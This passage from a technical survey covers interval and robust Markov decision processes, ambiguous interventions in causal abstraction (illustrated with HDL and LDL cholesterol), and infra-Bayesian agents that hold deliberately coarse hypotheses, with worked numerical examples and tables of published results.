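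The theorems hold for any choice of cells, but the width of the bounds depends on that choice. An agent interested in one gamble could merge all the states in which that gamble pays the same amount. Erreygers and De Bock warn that this may leave so few cells that the bounds are too wide to use. They recommend cells that match some natural higher-level description of the system. Such cells also let the agent price several gambles with one model.

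### Interval decision processes

An agent that chooses actions needs a set of transition probabilities for each action. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) proposes giving each transition probability and reward a lower and an upper bound, and suggests representing merged states as one use. For each action and each pair of cells, the lower bound is the smallest probability with which any fine state in the first cell enters the second, and the upper bound is the largest. The result is an interval decision process. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) combines such processes with an approximate form of bisimulation to shrink large Markov chains.

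Givan and colleagues assign each cell an interval of values instead of a single value. Under a fixed policy, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest value that the policy has in any decision process within the bounds. To find a good policy, the agent can use robust value iteration, which works as follows:

1. Give every cell a value of 0.
2. For each cell and action, find the least favourable transition probabilities that the intervals allow. Start each next cell at its lower bound, then hand out the remaining probability from the lowest-valued cell upwards, filling each cell to its upper bound before moving on.
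3. Work out the action's expected future value under those probabilities, discount it, and add the immediate reward.
4. Take the result for the best action as the cell's new value, and return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

For step 2, suppose the next cells have values 1, 4 and 10, with probability intervals of 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5. The lower bounds sum to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. Adding 0.2 to the cell with value 1 and the other 0.2 to the cell with value 4 gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the lower expectation is 4.3. Filling the cells in the opposite order gives the upper expectation, 6.7.

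Now suppose that colourless objects stay colourless and that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that starts with a colourful object. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. If it leaves a colourful object alone, the object fades with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Varnishing the object reduces the reward by 0.2. It helps blue objects but not red ones, and narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.4. In the first round, leaving the object alone is worth 1 and varnishing is worth 0.8. In the second, leaving it alone is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.36 and varnishing is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.34. From the third round on, varnishing is worth more, starting at about 1.53 against 1.49.

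| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave the object alone | 1.56 | 3.57 |
| Always varnish | 1.74 | 2.86 |

Givan and colleagues define a pessimistic best policy, which has the highest lower value, and an optimistic one, which has the highest upper value. Here the pessimistic policy is to varnish the object, as gamma-maximin also requires, and the optimistic policy is to leave it alone.

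*Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) restates a result of Givan and colleagues that makes these intervals meaningful. For any fixed policy, a single exact decision process within the bounds gives the lowest value from every cell at once, and another gives the highest. Wu and Koutsoukos also extend the method to an agent that wants to reach a goal and does not discount the future. Discounting normally guarantees that value iteration converges, so they prove convergence separately for this case. They show that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

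### Why not take an average?

Averaging the transition probabilities of merged states gives an ordinary decision process, with single probabilities instead of sets, which is easier to solve but can make a target look harder or easier to reach than it is. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*. An agent can reach a target with a probability of at most 0.6, by taking one action and then another. If it merges two of the states and averages, the maximum appears to be 0.5. If it merges a third state with them, the maximum appears to be 1, because the merged model lets it repeat one action until it succeeds, which it can't do in the original process.

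The averaged model's answer can therefore be too low or too high, and we can't tell which from that model alone. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the true maximum always lies between the interval model's lowest and highest values.

*RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) shows that caution about merged states can also lead to better choices. Ordinary averaging gives each original state in a cell a fixed weight. In RAAM, an imagined adversary chooses the weights, but the sum of the absolute changes from those fixed weights can be at most ω. With ω = 0 the method is ordinary averaging, and with ω = 2 the adversary can choose any weights.

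The method takes recorded transitions and a given division into cells. For each action and each original state, it estimates the reward and the probabilities of entering each cell. It then runs robust value iteration, with the adversary choosing weights in step 2. The agent takes the action chosen for a cell in every original state of that cell.

The adversary's best reply is to move ω/2 of the weight from the states where the agent would do best to the one where it would do worst. Suppose four states have equal weights and an action is worth 1, 2, 3 and 6 in them, for an average of 3. With ω = 0.5, the adversary moves all of the last state's weight to the first, and the value falls to 1.75. With ω = 2, it falls to 1.

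Petrik and Subramanian compare the method's policy with the best policy that takes the same action throughout each cell. Let γ be the discount factor. Let ε be the largest error, over all states, that remains after giving each cell the single value that best approximates the best policy's values. The method's total loss with ω = 2 is at most

2ε/(1 − γ),

whereas for averaging with fixed, uniform weights the corresponding limit is

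4γε/(1 − γ)².

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the limit for averaging, 396, guarantees nothing. The limit for the robust method is 2.

According to the proof, the gain arises because a policy's worst-case return never exceeds its true return when ω = 2. The method picks the policy with the highest worst-case return, so the chosen policy's true return is at least the worst-case return of the best policy. The loss therefore depends only on how well the cells describe the best policy. Averaging can pick a bad policy because the merged model overestimates its return.

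Petrik and Subramanian tested this on a simulated pendulum that the agent has to keep upright, using a grid of 1,600 cells. They rewarded a tilted position with a bonus that only a poor policy could collect. The robust method was much more stable than averaging as they increased the bonus. One round of updates took 8.8 milliseconds with ω = 2, compared with 8.7 for averaging. Both methods solved the problem easily without the bonus, and Petrik and Subramanian accept that not every problem will benefit.

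### What intervals lose in a single step

Giving a merged state a separate interval for each next cell can allow behaviour that none of the original states could produce. Suppose red objects turn into small or large cubes, and blue objects turn into small or large balls, with probability 0.5 for each size. After merging red and blue, the agent has an interval from 0 to 0.5 for each of the four outcomes. These intervals allow the probability of a small object to be 0, if large cubes and large balls have probability 0.5 each, or 1, if small cubes and small balls do, even though it is 0.5 for both colours.

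If the agent also merged the four outcomes into "small" and "large", its interval for "small" would be exactly 0.5. So a finer list of next states can make the bounds worse in interval models. An agent that chooses weights for the original states, as in Petrik and Subramanian's method, avoids this problem because any weighting of red and blue gives "small" a probability of 0.5.

The original states are harder to work with when each cell contains infinitely many of them, as with a vehicle's position. For such problems, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, keep the intervals but add bounds on possibly overlapping groups of next cells. They call the result a multi-interval model.

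In the main example, the noise has five equally likely parts. From a given cell, part 1 takes the system to cell 1 or 2, part 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to part 5, which takes it to cell 5 or 6. An ordinary interval model allows probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for the first three cells and 0 for the rest, which is impossible because part 5 always leads to cell 5 or 6. Adding bounds for the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} rules out this distribution but still allows 2/5 on cell 2, 2/5 on cell 3 and 1/5 on cell 6. That is also impossible, because part 4 always leads to cell 4 or 5. Bounds for all five overlapping pairs exclude both distributions.

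Gracia and Lahijanian also propose a set-valued model, which uses Dempster's idea of mapping each point to a set. Each part of the noise has a fixed probability of leading to its group of cells, and the adversary then picks a cell within the group. The worst expected value is

sum over noise parts of (probability of the part) × (lowest value of any cell in its group),

so the agent has only to find some minimums and add them up. They prove that for given cells and noise parts, the set-valued model allows no distribution that a multi-interval model would exclude, whatever groups the latter uses. Its bounds are therefore at least as tight.

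Their tests measure the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely. The minutes in brackets are the time needed to compute the bounds, and the controller where there was one to find:

| Test | Intervals | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in two dimensions, 901 cells | 0.156 (0.6) | 0.099 (3.7) | 0.083 (0.7) |
| The same vehicle, 5,626 cells | 0.048 (16.9) | 0.023 (56.7) | 0.020 (4.5) |
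| Vehicle in three dimensions, 27,001 cells | 0.885 (4.7) | 0.740 (347.8) | 0.558 (10.6) |
| Four heated rooms, 20,737 cells | 0.150 (1.1) | 0.102 (110.2) | 0.021 (6.8) |

The three-dimensional vehicle example shows how cautious a valid bound can be. With ordinary intervals, the guaranteed probability of success averaged about 0.05 over a sample of starting cells, while the same controller succeeded about 87% of the time in simulation. The set-valued model raised the guarantee to about 0.41 with the noise divided into 37 parts, and to about 0.71 with 101 parts.

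### What the coarse model loses over several steps

Even a model that describes each single step as well as possible can give probability bounds that are too wide over two steps. Suppose an object in state *a* moves to *b* with probability 0.8 and to *c* with probability 0.2, while an object in *b* moves to *a* with probability 0.4 and to *c* with probability 0.6. An object that reaches *c* stays there. The chance of reaching *c* within two steps is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 from *a* and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 from *b*, so the agent doesn't need to know in which of these two states the object started.

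If the agent merges *a* and *b*, the merged state goes to *c* with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 at each step. The lowest chance of reaching *c* within two steps is then 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the highest is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Both figures come from processes that can't occur. The figure of 0.36 requires the object to behave like *a* twice in a row, but an object that leaves *a* without reaching *c* always goes to *b*. The coarse model doesn't record whether the object was in *a* or *b*, so it allows the object to behave like either one at the second step.

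The problem persists over longer horizons. The true chance of reaching *c* within ten steps is about 0.997, but the coarse lower bound is about 0.893. The expected number of steps to reach *c* is about 2.6 from *a* and 2.1 from *b*, while the coarse model gives a range of 1.7 to 5.

### Splitting the cells that matter

The agent can narrow these bounds by undoing part of the merge. If the cell contains only *a* and *b*, splitting it restores the original process, so the agent no longer has fewer states to track. But suppose the cell also contains a state *d* that behaves like *a*, going to *b* with probability 0.8 and to *c* with probability 0.2, and that *b* goes to *a* and *d* with probability 0.2 each. Merging all three states still gives bounds of 0.36 and 0.84. Merging only *a* and *d* gives exactly 0.68 and uses one more cell than merging all three.

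Splitting a cell can't widen the bounds if the coarse model takes the minimum over the original states, as Erreygers and De Bock's does, because each new cell has fewer states to minimise over. In interval models, splitting can widen the bounds, as the cubes and balls example showed, but in practice it usually narrows them. In Gracia and Lahijanian's two-dimensional test, going from 901 cells to 5,626 cut the interval model's average gap from 0.156 to 0.048, but the computation took 27 times as long.

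Schmidt and colleagues sort states into cells by the facts that determine whether the agent will succeed. They first compute each state's probability of success or failure, then look for minimal combinations of facts that are enough to put a state in the high-probability or low-probability group. States that satisfy the same combinations go into the same cell. In one example, a taxi has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery, and one such combination is a charged battery together with a position at the charging station. When the concern is the battery, the passenger's location makes no difference, so the agent can ignore it.

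The simplest version of this method kept fewer than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 standard test problems. A version that repeats the analysis for successive groups of states produced more cells but better results, with narrow bounds on 10 of the 14 problems and good policies on 5. The method's weakness is that the agent must solve the full process before simplifying it. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid this by finding the important facts in a small version of each problem and applying them to larger ones. This shrank the larger models to less than 20% of their original size, but the resulting policies ranged from close to the best possible to the worst possible.

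### Linking the choices

Instead of splitting the cells, the agent can keep them and stop the adversary from choosing afresh each time. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two ways to do this. The agent can require the adversary to keep to its earlier choices, or link the choices made in different states or for different actions.

The link between the probabilities at different steps must be chosen correctly. In the two-step example, one possible link requires the merged state to go to *c* with the same probability *q* at every step. This doesn't narrow the bounds, because *q* = 0.2 still gives 0.36 and *q* = 0.6 still gives 0.84. It also excludes the true process, just as a fixed probability did in the earlier example of red objects that turn blue.

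The link that works requires choices of *a* and *b* to alternate. This gives exactly 0.68. But to enforce it, the agent must remember which choice came last, which requires the distinction between *a* and *b* that it removed by merging them.

A longer time step avoids this. Over two steps, an object reaches *c* with probability 0.68 from both *a* and *b*, so the merge is exact if each time step in the model covers two ordinary steps. For an odd number of steps, the agent can add one ordinary step at the end. Over three steps, this gives a range from 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.744 to 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.872, which are the true probabilities for *a* and *b*. Choosing the probability afresh at each step would widen the range to 0.488 to 0.936. In a decision process, however, the agent would have to model every pair of actions it might take during a two-step period.

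Linked choices can also make computation harder. Robust value iteration works because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, so the agent can treat each state separately. Russel (2019) reports in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the sets are convex and independent from state to state, but is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for the general case is unlikely to exist.

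Linking the choices for different actions within one state is easier, and it can matter just as much. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in state *x* and behind the right door in state *y*, and the agent has merged the two states. The agent is guaranteed nothing if the adversary can choose between *x* and *y* after seeing which door the agent opens, but if the adversary must choose without seeing the door, the agent can toss a coin and win with probability 1/2. Suilen and colleagues point out that researchers often don't state what they assume the adversary sees, even though this assumption can change both the best policy and its value.

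Schmidt and colleagues also use a game in which the adversary picks the original state first and the agent sees it before picking an action. In the example with the doors, the agent would always win. This version usually gave the tightest bounds in their tests, sometimes with no gap. It suits a planner who computes a policy with the merged model but can still look up the original state when acting. An agent that can no longer tell *x* from *y* cannot carry out such a policy.

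## Merged variables in causal models and ambiguous interventions

So far the agent has known what each of its actions was, and merging has only made their outcomes less precise. An agent can also merge the variables it acts on, which can make the actions themselves ambiguous. Suppose a doctor plans to "bring total cholesterol to medium". Different mixtures of cholesterol can give the same total, so this instruction covers several actions. The doctor can't predict the result unless all of those actions have the same effect.

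Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when the value an agent sets for a variable doesn't settle the values of the underlying variables that cause the outcome. Rubenstein and colleagues recount the real history behind their cholesterol example. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials that assigned patients to different diets. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, and others found that it lowered the risk. The usual explanation is that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which protects against it, and that different diets raised different kinds. No exact causal transformation leads from a model with both kinds to a model with only the total.

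### Setting total cholesterol to medium

In Spirtes and Scheines's model, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if exactly one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
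| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

If the doctor brings the total to medium with high LDL and low HDL, the risk is 0.8. If she does it with high HDL and low LDL, the risk is 0.1. The risk in the whole population is

0.48 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484,

so the same instruction could make patients much worse off or much better off than average. Setting the total to low or to high is not ambiguous, because there is only one way to do either.

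Among people whose total is already medium, the risk is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1)/0.44, or about 0.61. A large enough survey could estimate this to any desired precision. But the figure depends on the natural mixture, in which about 73% of people at medium have high LDL, so it predicts the effect of a treatment only if the treatment produces the same mixture. The doctor can therefore have a single precise probability for the risk among people already at medium and a very imprecise one for the risk among people she moves to medium, and surveying more people won't make the second more precise.

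### When only the total matters

Spirtes and Scheines then make the risk depend only on the total: 0.1 at low, 0.3 at medium and 0.8 at high. Both ways of reaching medium now give a risk of 0.3, so they call the effect determinate.

The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium is determinate only for heart disease. The model contains two other diseases. Disease 1 has a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, and Disease 2 has a probability of 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.3 if it is low. Bringing the total to medium through HDL gives 0.9 for Disease 1 and 0.3 for Disease 2, while doing it through LDL gives 0.2 and 0.8. Merging the two kinds of cholesterol is therefore safe only for a doctor who cares about heart disease alone.

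Someone who has never measured HDL or LDL may still detect the problem. People with Disease 1 are more likely to have high HDL. With the original risks, the probability of heart disease among people with medium total cholesterol is about 0.36 for those who have Disease 1 and 0.77 for those who don't. With the changed risks, it is 0.3 for both groups. So if another variable still predicts the outcome among people with the same total, the total may combine HDL and LDL levels that carry different risks.

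Ignoring possible ambiguity can also produce a false finding of no effect. Both diseases are correlated with the total but not with each other. If the total caused Disease 1, whatever connects Disease 2 to the total would also connect Disease 2 to Disease 1. An algorithm that assumes every manipulation is unambiguous therefore reports that changing the total has no effect on Disease 1. Yet a diet that raised HDL from low to high would raise the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. Spirtes and Scheines replace "none" with "can't tell" in such cases.

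They also had to weaken a standard assumption, faithfulness, to allow for any determinate effects. Faithfulness rules out independences that hold only because certain numbers happen to match. The effect on heart disease is determinate only because the two ways of reaching medium happen to carry the same risk, which is a match of this kind.

### Four answers

What should the doctor say when someone asks what setting the total to medium does? Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers.

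Without further evidence, the most she can say is that the risk will be either 0.1 or 0.8. This is the pullback applied to actions, since she keeps every fine intervention that the coarse one might stand for. If a treatment might work through LDL in some patients and through HDL in others, the overall risk could also be anywhere in between.

She could instead put a prior over the ways of intervening. If the treatment works through LDL with probability *w*, the risk is 0.1 + 0.7*w*, which is above the population's 0.484 when *w* is more than about 0.55. Whether the treatment looks harmful therefore depends on *w*, which no survey of untreated people can measure.

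A third option is to say "can't tell". This is safe, but it discards her knowledge that the risk will be at least 0.1 and at most 0.8.

The last option is to report one of the possible numbers, such as 0.1, as if it were the only one. Spirtes and Scheines call this misleading, and point out that a randomised trial would produce just such a number. A trial of a drug that works through HDL would give a risk of 0.1, and so would a repeat with the same drug. The data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give 0.8. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients comparable, but everyone in the treated group still gets the same drug.

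### Where a prior over actions could come from

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, take the prior over merged values from how often each one usually occurs. In their example, a data scientist merges two cheap insurance plans, one that approves 90% of claims and one that approves 10%. When the first of two companies sells a cheap plan, it sells the 90% plan 80% of the time, so they take "give this customer a cheap plan" to mean an approval probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells the 10% plan 80% of the time, which gives 0.26.

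Merging the plans also changes the causal graph. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan it sells. In the coarse model, the company still affects approval after the data scientist has fixed the type of plan, so the graph needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the new graph captures all the constraints on the coarse variables.

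For cholesterol, their method would give 0.61. That is a reasonable forecast if treatments resemble natural variation, but there is no reason to expect that of a new drug. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lost in Aggregation* that an agent who equates setting a value with waiting for it to occur may mistake confounding for causation. Such an agent also cannot make predictions about values that never occur naturally.

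Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution over its components, even if nobody states it. In the linear models they study, the range of possible effects can be unlimited. Suppose a treatment is the sum of two components, and the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the first and by 2 for each unit of the second. Raising the first by two units and lowering the second by one raises the total by one unit but leaves the outcome unchanged. Other changes to the components that raise the total by one unit can have any effect on the outcome, so an agent that knows nothing about how a policy will change the components has a vacuous belief about its effect.

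Economists often estimate the effect of such a treatment with an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. One well-known study used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for how long they stayed in school. In the example above, if an instrument shifts both components equally, the estimate converges to 1.5 as the data grow. That figure is correct only for policies that also raise both components equally.

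The effect doesn't depend on the policy if each component's effect on the outcome is proportional to its weight in the total. For schooling, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school, which Tsao and colleagues regard as a very strong assumption.

### Restricting the permitted interventions

Researchers on causal abstraction often avoid the problem by listing which interventions a coarse model covers. If the list contains only treatments that reach medium through HDL, the coarse model can correctly predict a risk of 0.1. But whoever draws up the list has to distinguish HDL from LDL, and the coarse model leaves that distinction out.

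*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves that if we recognise the permitted interventions by whether their results match a model's predictions, every model that fits the passive observations passes every test. In the paper's example, a modeller believes that *A* causes *B* and predicts that setting *B* to 5 will leave *A* unchanged. An experimenter brings *B* to 5 and finds that *A* has changed too. The modeller replies that the experimenter must have intervened on *A* as well, and accepts an experiment only when the result matches her prediction. The paper also proves that any rule for matching actions to interventions that meets four attractive conditions is circular in this way.

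A researcher who dismissed every diet trial with unwelcome results as "not a proper change in total cholesterol" would make the same mistake. The list should therefore identify treatments by features such as a drug's name or a protocol's steps, not by their effect on the outcome.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) avoids merging variables by keeping total cholesterol in the same model as its parts, linked by a constraint instead of a causal equation. This suits medical practice, because LDL is hard to measure directly and laboratories estimate it from the total and other readings. Someone intervening in such a model can specify which variables they are disconnecting from their usual causes, and so distinguish different ways of changing the total.

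### Measuring the error

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the error in a coarse model, accepting that such a model will usually be somewhat wrong. For each permitted intervention on the fine model, it compares the two results that an exact transformation requires to be equal. In the basic version, the error is the largest distance between these results over all interventions and all settings of the noise terms. For probabilistic models, the distance is averaged over the noise, and the error is still the largest value over all interventions. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) makes a similar worst-case comparison between probability distributions, for agents that choose repeatedly among a set of options.

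Suppose a coarse model predicts a single risk *r* after the total is set to medium. Its worst-case error, the largest possible difference between *r* and the actual risk, is the larger of *r* − 0.1 and 0.8 − *r*. This is smallest at *r* = 0.45, where it equals 0.35. If the model used the survey figure of 0.61, its worst-case error would be 0.51. A prediction of 0.45 with an error of up to 0.35 gives the range from 0.1 to 0.8 again, so reporting the prediction with its error amounts to reporting lower and upper probabilities.

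Judging a coarse intervention by its worst case can be too pessimistic. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the warmth evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller assign probabilities to the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention and average the error over them. The average no longer guarantees a limit on the error for every way of carrying it out. If 95% of treatments work through LDL and the model predicts 0.8, its average error is 0.035, but its error for the other 5% is 0.7.

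The error also depends on which outcomes the modeller includes and how she weights them. When heart disease depends only on the total, a coarse model can predict heart disease with no error, but its worst-case error for Disease 1 is still at least 0.35.

### Learning a map that holds up across environments

The third response is to use data to learn a merging map that still works when the environment changes. In a causal model, the environment is the probability distribution of the noise terms. An exact transformation has to hold in one environment, while a uniform transformation has to hold in every environment. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) aim for a requirement between these two, a map that works across a set of plausible environments.

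Their map is a matrix *T* that turns fine variables into weighted sums. Their method, DiRoCA, looks for the matrix that achieves

the minimum over *T* of the maximum over environments in a set of [the average over interventions of the abstraction error],

where the abstraction error is again the gap between intervening before merging and intervening after.

DiRoCA builds the set of environments around an estimate from data, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. Shifting every noise value by 0.5 moves probability a root-mean-square distance of 0.5, and so does shifting a random 1% of the values by 5. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the estimate, so it is a credal set over the noise. DiRoCA uses one ball for the fine model and another for the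 coarse model, and pairs every environment in the first with every environment in the second.

To find *T*, the method first recovers the noise terms by subtracting from each variable the part that its causes explain. It then shifts these noise values, within the radius, to make the error as large as possible, and adjusts *T* to reduce that error. It repeats these last two steps until the result settles.

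Felekis and colleagues prove that, for any chosen probability below 1, a large enough radius makes the set contain the true environment with that probability. With more than two variables, this radius shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of samples and *d* is the number of variables in the fine model, so halving it with six variables takes 64 times as much data. They also derive an upper limit on the worst-case error of any given *T*.

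The table shows the average errors from several of their tests. Units differ between rows. The non-robust method is the same procedure with a radius of zero.

| Test | Non-robust | Radius from theory | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing, noisy data | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
| Images of coloured digits, noisy data | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |
| Coloured digits rotated by 90 degrees, error in % | 3,585.9 | 106.4 | 30.7 |
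| Lung cancer simulation, unexpected nonlinear mechanisms | 338.7 | 500.1 | 327.4 |
| Lung cancer simulation, faulty intervention map | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |

The gains on the digits are very large, even against the best competing method, which had errors of 470.7 on the noisy images and 287.9% on the rotated ones. The battery result is weaker because the standard deviations were around 150. In the linear simulations, the non-robust method did slightly better with little or no added noise, since the robust method is designed for the worst case.

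The last column is also optimistic, because it uses whichever radius did best in each test, and an agent would not know that radius in advance. The theory gave a radius of 0.11 for the lung cancer simulation, where 4 worked best, and about 62 for the digits, where 20 worked best.

The test most relevant to ambiguous interventions used a faulty intervention map. DiRoCA assumes that someone has already worked out which coarse intervention each fine one corresponds to. When Felekis and colleagues reassigned some of these matches, the best radius reduced the error by less than half a percent, and the radius from theory increased it by about 50%. In a nonlinear version of the simulation, however, the best radius cut the error under misspecification from 18.7 to 9.1. So protection against a changed environment sometimes also protects against other mistakes, but an agent can't rely on it.

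### Two sources of imprecision

An agent may be unsure about the environment, or unsure which action a coarse intervention stands for. Suppose the doctor knows only that between 10% and 30% of people have high HDL, and the rest of the original model stays the same.

| | 20% have high HDL | 10% to 30% have high HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Risk among people observed at medium | 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Risk after setting the total to medium | 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.1 or 0.8 |

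Uncertainty about the environment affects the first row but not the second, because an intervention that fixes both kinds of cholesterol overrides whatever levels people had before. A larger Wasserstein ball would not cover the imprecision in the second row, and a better survey would not reduce it.

Many real treatments involve uncertainty about both which variable they change and how the other is distributed. Suppose one pill makes LDL high in everyone who takes it and leaves HDL alone, while another makes HDL high and leaves LDL alone. The risk is between 0.65 and 0.75 with the LDL pill, depending on how many people have high HDL, and 0.18 with the HDL pill. A doctor who knows only that a pill "raises total cholesterol" must allow for anything from 0.18 to 0.75. If she learns that exactly 20% of people have high HDL, her range narrows only to 0.18 to 0.70. If she instead learns which pill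 it is, she gets exactly 0.18 for the HDL pill or a range of 0.65 to 0.75 for the LDL pill.

DiRoCA takes the worst case over environments but only averages over interventions, so a map can score well while failing badly for a rare way of intervening. An agent that also wanted protection against such failures would have to take the worst case over interventions as well.

Later in 2026, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues extended the treatment of environments in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*. They ask how a result from one population carries over to another, for example how a respiratory therapy tested in city hospitals would affect patients in a rural region. They allow some of the causal mechanisms to differ as well as the noise, and compute an interval for the effect in the new population. In their tests, the intervals contained the true value when the radius was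 large enough for the actual shift. They state that their setting doesn't aggregate variables, so the intervals don't cover the imprecision that merging creates.

Other methods try to learn which merge to use. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) classifies them by what the user must already know. One method takes the two causal models and the grouping of variables as given. Another, Targeted Causal Reduction, starts from an outcome of interest and learns both the coarse causes and the intervention map. Starting from the outcome makes sense in the cholesterol example. If the doctor counts high as 1 and low as 0, and records LDL minus HDL instead of their sum, she merges only two groups, people with both kinds low and people with both high. Their risks are 0.4 and 0.3, so the most ambiguous intervention on the new variable leaves a gap of 0.1, compared with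 0.7 for the total.

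## Infra-Bayesian agents and deliberately coarse hypotheses

An agent much smaller than its world has no fine-grained model of it, unlike a doctor who merges two kinds of cholesterol but could have kept them apart. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy point out that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large state space. They therefore want agents to use hypotheses that leave things out on purpose. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability measures. It is true if the actual probabilities lie in the set, so it can be true even though it is incomplete.

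The usual guarantees for a Bayesian agent require one of its hypotheses to describe the environment exactly. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy discusses an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a simple rule, and the agent has no idea what determines the bits on odd days. A bad guess about the odd days can stop it from learning the rule for even days.

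For example, suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.9 on even days and is always 1 on odd days. Hypothesis A gives 1 a probability of 0.9 on even days and 0.5 on odd days. Hypothesis B gives it 0.5 on even days and 0.9 on odd days. A is right about even days, but B predicts odd days so much better that each pair of days multiplies the odds in B's favour by about 1.25 on average. The agent becomes almost certain of B and keeps giving 1 a probability of 0.5 on even days.

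An infra-Bayesian agent can replace A with the set of all measures that give 1 a probability of 0.9 on each even day, independently of everything earlier. This set contains the truth, and it is deliberately coarse because it places no constraint on odd days. Filan asks what the agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answers that any average is again a single measure, so the agent would have a guarantee only if the environment matched that measure.

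### From credal sets to infradistributions

The general object in this theory is an infradistribution. The simplest kind, which Kosoy and Appel call crisp, is just a credal set, and the agent chooses by gamma-maximin. Other kinds attach two numbers to each measure. One is a scale, which records how well the measure has predicted events so far. The other is a constant, which records what the agent would have received in cases that did not occur. The value of a gamble *f* is then

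the minimum over measures in the set of [scale × (expected value of *f*) + constant].

Because of these numbers, the agent doesn't abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent with the three-colour urn holds a ticket that pays 1 on blue. If a friend reports that the object is not blue, the agent can choose a second ticket, on red or on colourless. The two ends of its credal set give red probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4.

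| Plan | Value if red has 0.2 | Value if red has 0.4 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose red if not blue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Choose colourless if not blue | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent plans to choose red, and then the friend reports "not blue". If the agent conditions each measure separately, the lower probability is 0.4 for red and about 0.43 for colourless, so it switches to colourless. An infra-Bayesian agent instead gives the first measure a scale of 0.5, which is that measure's probability of "not blue", and a constant of 0.5, which is the expected pay-off from the blue ticket. It gives the second measure a scale of 0.7 and a constant of 0.3. Red is still worth 0.7 and colourless 0.6, so the agent keeps to its plan. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already proposed an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms.

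An infradistribution can contain infinitely many measures, but most of them never determine the minimum. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) store only the finitely many that can. For the urn, these are the two ends of the segment. The agents can also combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight, while a Knightian mixture takes the union of the sets without weights. Knightian mixtures are named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about uncertainty that can't be reduced to probabilities. If one hypothesis gives red probability 1 and the other gives blue probability 1, a ticket on red is worth 0.5 under an equal classical mixture and 0 under a Knightian one.

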